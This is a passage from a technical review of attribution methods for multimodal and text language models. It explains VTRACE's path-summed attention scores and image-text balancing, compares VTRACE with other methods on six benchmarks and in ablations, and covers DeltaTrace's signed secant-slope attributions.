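where αₕ is the weight that head h gives to token i, and u is the total attention update at token j. The dot product measures how far the vector points in the direction of the update.

Suppose the cap patch sends (5, 2), two wall patches send (5, −1) each, the attention weights are equal, and the update is (4, 3). Without the subtraction, the projections onto the update are 5.2 for the cap and 3.4 for each wall patch, so all three look important. The average of the three vectors is (5, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 2) for the cap and (0, −1) for each wall patch, and the projections become 1.2 and −0.6. The cap keeps a positive link and the wall patches get zero. The drawback is that the subtraction also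 removes content common to all the patches, such as a purple tint over the whole photograph, so it no longer counts toward any patch's link.

VTRACE next divides all the links by the largest one to get the matrix Ŵ. The table shows an invented example with two patches, two reasoning words and an answer.

| Source | Link to "wearing" | Link to "badge" | Link to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap patch | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
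| Sky patch | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| "wearing" | – | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "badge" | – | – | 1.00 |

By direct links alone, the sky matters more than the cap. The cap has four paths to the answer, and multiplying the links along each path and adding the results gives

0.02 + 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.82

The sky's paths add up to only 0.10. A method that followed just the strongest path would give the cap 0.30.

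For a long response, listing the paths would be impossible, but matrix algebra adds them up in one step. Entry (i, j) of Ŵ² contains the total over all paths with two links, Ŵ³ does the same for three links, and so on. With a factor γ that can make longer paths count less, the total is

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

The series ends because every link goes to a later token, so the length of the sequence limits the number of links in a path. Multiplying I + γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + … by I − γŴ leaves only I, which proves the formula. The researchers got the best results with γ = 1, which counts long paths in full.

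Each token r then gets the score

uᵣ = (1 + In(r)) × Out(r)

where Out(r) is the total from r to the words under study and In(r) is the total that reaches r from earlier tokens. The first factor corrects for position. Take four tokens with every link equal to 1. The first token has four paths to the last, the second has two and the third has one, so Out alone would favour early tokens. The factors 1 + In are 1, 2 and 4, and all three tokens score 4. Metzger and colleagues wanted the same property when they corrected attention flow for position.

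The same factor makes the map harder to interpret. A path from the cap patch through the sky patch to the answer now adds to both patches' scores, so a patch can score highly for content that started elsewhere. This is the same problem as with the dog and the grass, and VTRACE doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Averaging Ŵ over the layers also discards their order. Within one run of the model, content that reaches "badge" in layer 30 can't then pass to the answer through layer 5, but the path sum may combine those two links. A word the model writes is fed back in at layer 1, but attention links don't include the step where the model chose that word. The sum is therefore best treated as a heuristic for indirect influence, and its usefulness depends on how well it performs in tests.

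### Balancing image and text

To rank image patches and words in a single list, VTRACE measures how much the response depends on each kind of input. It replaces all the image tokens with a padding token, then all the prompt's text tokens, then both, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls. It divides the joint effect with Shapley values for two players:

Image = ½ (D_image + D_both − D_text)

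Text = ½ (D_text + D_both − D_image)

If removing the image causes a drop of 30, removing the text causes a drop of 50 and removing both causes a drop of 100, the image gets 40 and the text gets 60. If the path scores add up to 10 for the image and 90 for the text, multiplying every image score by 6 raises the image's share to 60 out of 150, which is the required 40%. The ranking of the image patches stays the same. VTRACE skips this step if any quantity involved is zero or negative.

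The correction requires three extra runs of the model and addresses the difficulty with the truck example. Methods that trace internal signals may assign most of their score to option letters and punctuation even when the answer depends on the photograph. For a question about how many dogs a picture showed, VTRACE had seven image patches in its top ten tokens, while FlashTrace and information flow routes had none.

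### The comparison on six benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B answer questions from six benchmarks and recorded one response to each question, including the reasoning. They then removed or restored the input in up to 20 groups, from the highest-scored to the lowest, and measured the probability of that response. For images, they blurred the selected patches and ran the vision encoder again. The table gives the insertion area (higher is better) and then the deletion area (lower is better), for image tokens only.

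| Benchmark | Rollout | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (questions that need the image) | 0.539 / 0.439 | 0.563 / 0.384 | 0.555 / 0.394 | 0.600 / 0.352 |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 0.584 / 0.394 | 0.599 / 0.358 | 0.600 / 0.354 | 0.662 / 0.311 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 0.627 / 0.444 | 0.612 / 0.419 | 0.618 / 0.417 | 0.665 / 0.379 |
| MMMU-Pro (a harder version) | 0.604 / 0.444 | 0.593 / 0.413 | 0.583 / 0.429 | 0.645 / 0.378 |
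| MathVerse (mathematical diagrams) | 0.624 / 0.384 | 0.610 / 0.360 | 0.644 / 0.341 | 0.684 / 0.296 |
| VisualPuzzles (logic puzzles) | 0.525 / 0.380 | 0.531 / 0.324 | 0.510 / 0.358 | 0.557 / 0.309 |

VTRACE led on every benchmark, including when the team ranked image and text tokens together. On MMStar, its joint areas were 0.581 and 0.180, compared with 0.554 and 0.204 for FlashTrace. It led for both correct and incorrect responses. There were a few exceptions on other models. For example, on VisualPuzzles with InternVL3.5-8B, rollout had a slightly better insertion area for the image, 0.622 compared with 0.617.

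VTRACE's developers ran these tests themselves. None of the seven baselines in the main table is a single head's attention map, so the table can't show whether VTRACE improves on a well-chosen head, such as the ones that locate objects in LLaVA. The table also omits GLIMPSE and the original gradient rule, which both work on images and text. A random order would have been a useful baseline too, because the differences between methods are modest and rollout, which ignores the answer, beat AttnLRP on insertion in three of the six benchmarks.

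The test keeps the recorded reasoning in place while removing the image, so it captures image content stored in the vectors of later words but not the image's influence on which words the model chose. The team also forced each curve to move in only one direction. If blurring a patch makes the response more likely, the deletion curve stays flat instead of rising, which hides evidence against the response.

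The researchers removed parts of VTRACE to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Image: insertion / deletion | Image and text: insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 / 0.327 | 0.610 / 0.187 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.625 / 0.340 | 0.599 / 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 / 0.362 | 0.470 / 0.273 |
| Without balancing image and text | 0.631 / 0.327 | 0.602 / 0.200 |

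Adding up the paths provides most of the gain, and it also improved information flow routes when the team added it to that method. Balancing can't affect the image-only test, because it leaves the order of the patches unchanged. It helped a little in the joint test, where VTRACE has an advantage because it has already measured how the response changes when images and text are missing.

VTRACE needs no backward pass and reuses one matrix for all the words it explains. Its median running time was 0.24 seconds for one stretch of text and 0.26 seconds for every generated token. With about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 GB of memory, while AttnLRP used 87 GB.

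In four MMStar examples, the researchers also blurred patches one at a time and checked how much of the measured effect came from the fifth of patches each method ranked highest. VTRACE's patches covered the most in two examples, tied with FlowTracer's in the third, and came slightly behind AttnLRP's in the fourth. The fourth question asked for the colour of the ball nearest a snooker player, and VTRACE also highlighted the player and the edge of the table. The researchers suggest that VTRACE can miss an important region if the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect that region.

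### Signed scores from finite changes

VTRACE sets negative links to zero, so it can't show that a word or patch counted against an answer. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for text models that keeps negative scores. It runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with the selected prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence token. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens, so their scores add up to exactly that difference.

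To do this, it works backward through the network using secant slopes instead of gradients. A secant slope is the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. In the earlier example where a dog's head or its tail is enough, the score is min(1, h + t). With both patches present, the gradient is zero. Removing both changes h + t from 2 to 0 and the score from 1 to 0, so the secant slope is 0.5, and the head and tail get 0.5 each.

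In attention, both the weights A and the value vectors V change between the runs. DeltaTrace splits the change in the head's output O = AV as

ΔO = Ā ΔV + ΔA V̄

where Δ marks a difference between the runs and a bar marks their average. The equation is exact. The second term also gives credit to words that direct attention, such as a phrase in the question that specifies which of two people it is about. If an answer needs both of two patches, so that the score is h × t, the same rule gives each 0.5, whereas leave-one-out gave each a score of 1.

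Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, using Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion area on 10 of them. On a set of mathematics problems, its area was 0.232, against 0.349 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that asked for several separate facts from a long text. With eight facts, its area was 0.352, against 0.429 for DeltaTrace. But when the task was to find sentences hidden among distractors, the top tenth of DeltaTrace's tokens recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of those sentences than FlashTrace's did.

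DeltaTrace also has rules for linear attention, which has no attention weights for rollout and VTRACE to use. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines linear and standard attention, DeltaTrace had a lower deletion area than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks.

All of these tests used text. Applying DeltaTrace to a photograph would require a second version of the image with the evidence missing, and the patches' scores could depend on whether that version is blurred, blank or repainted.
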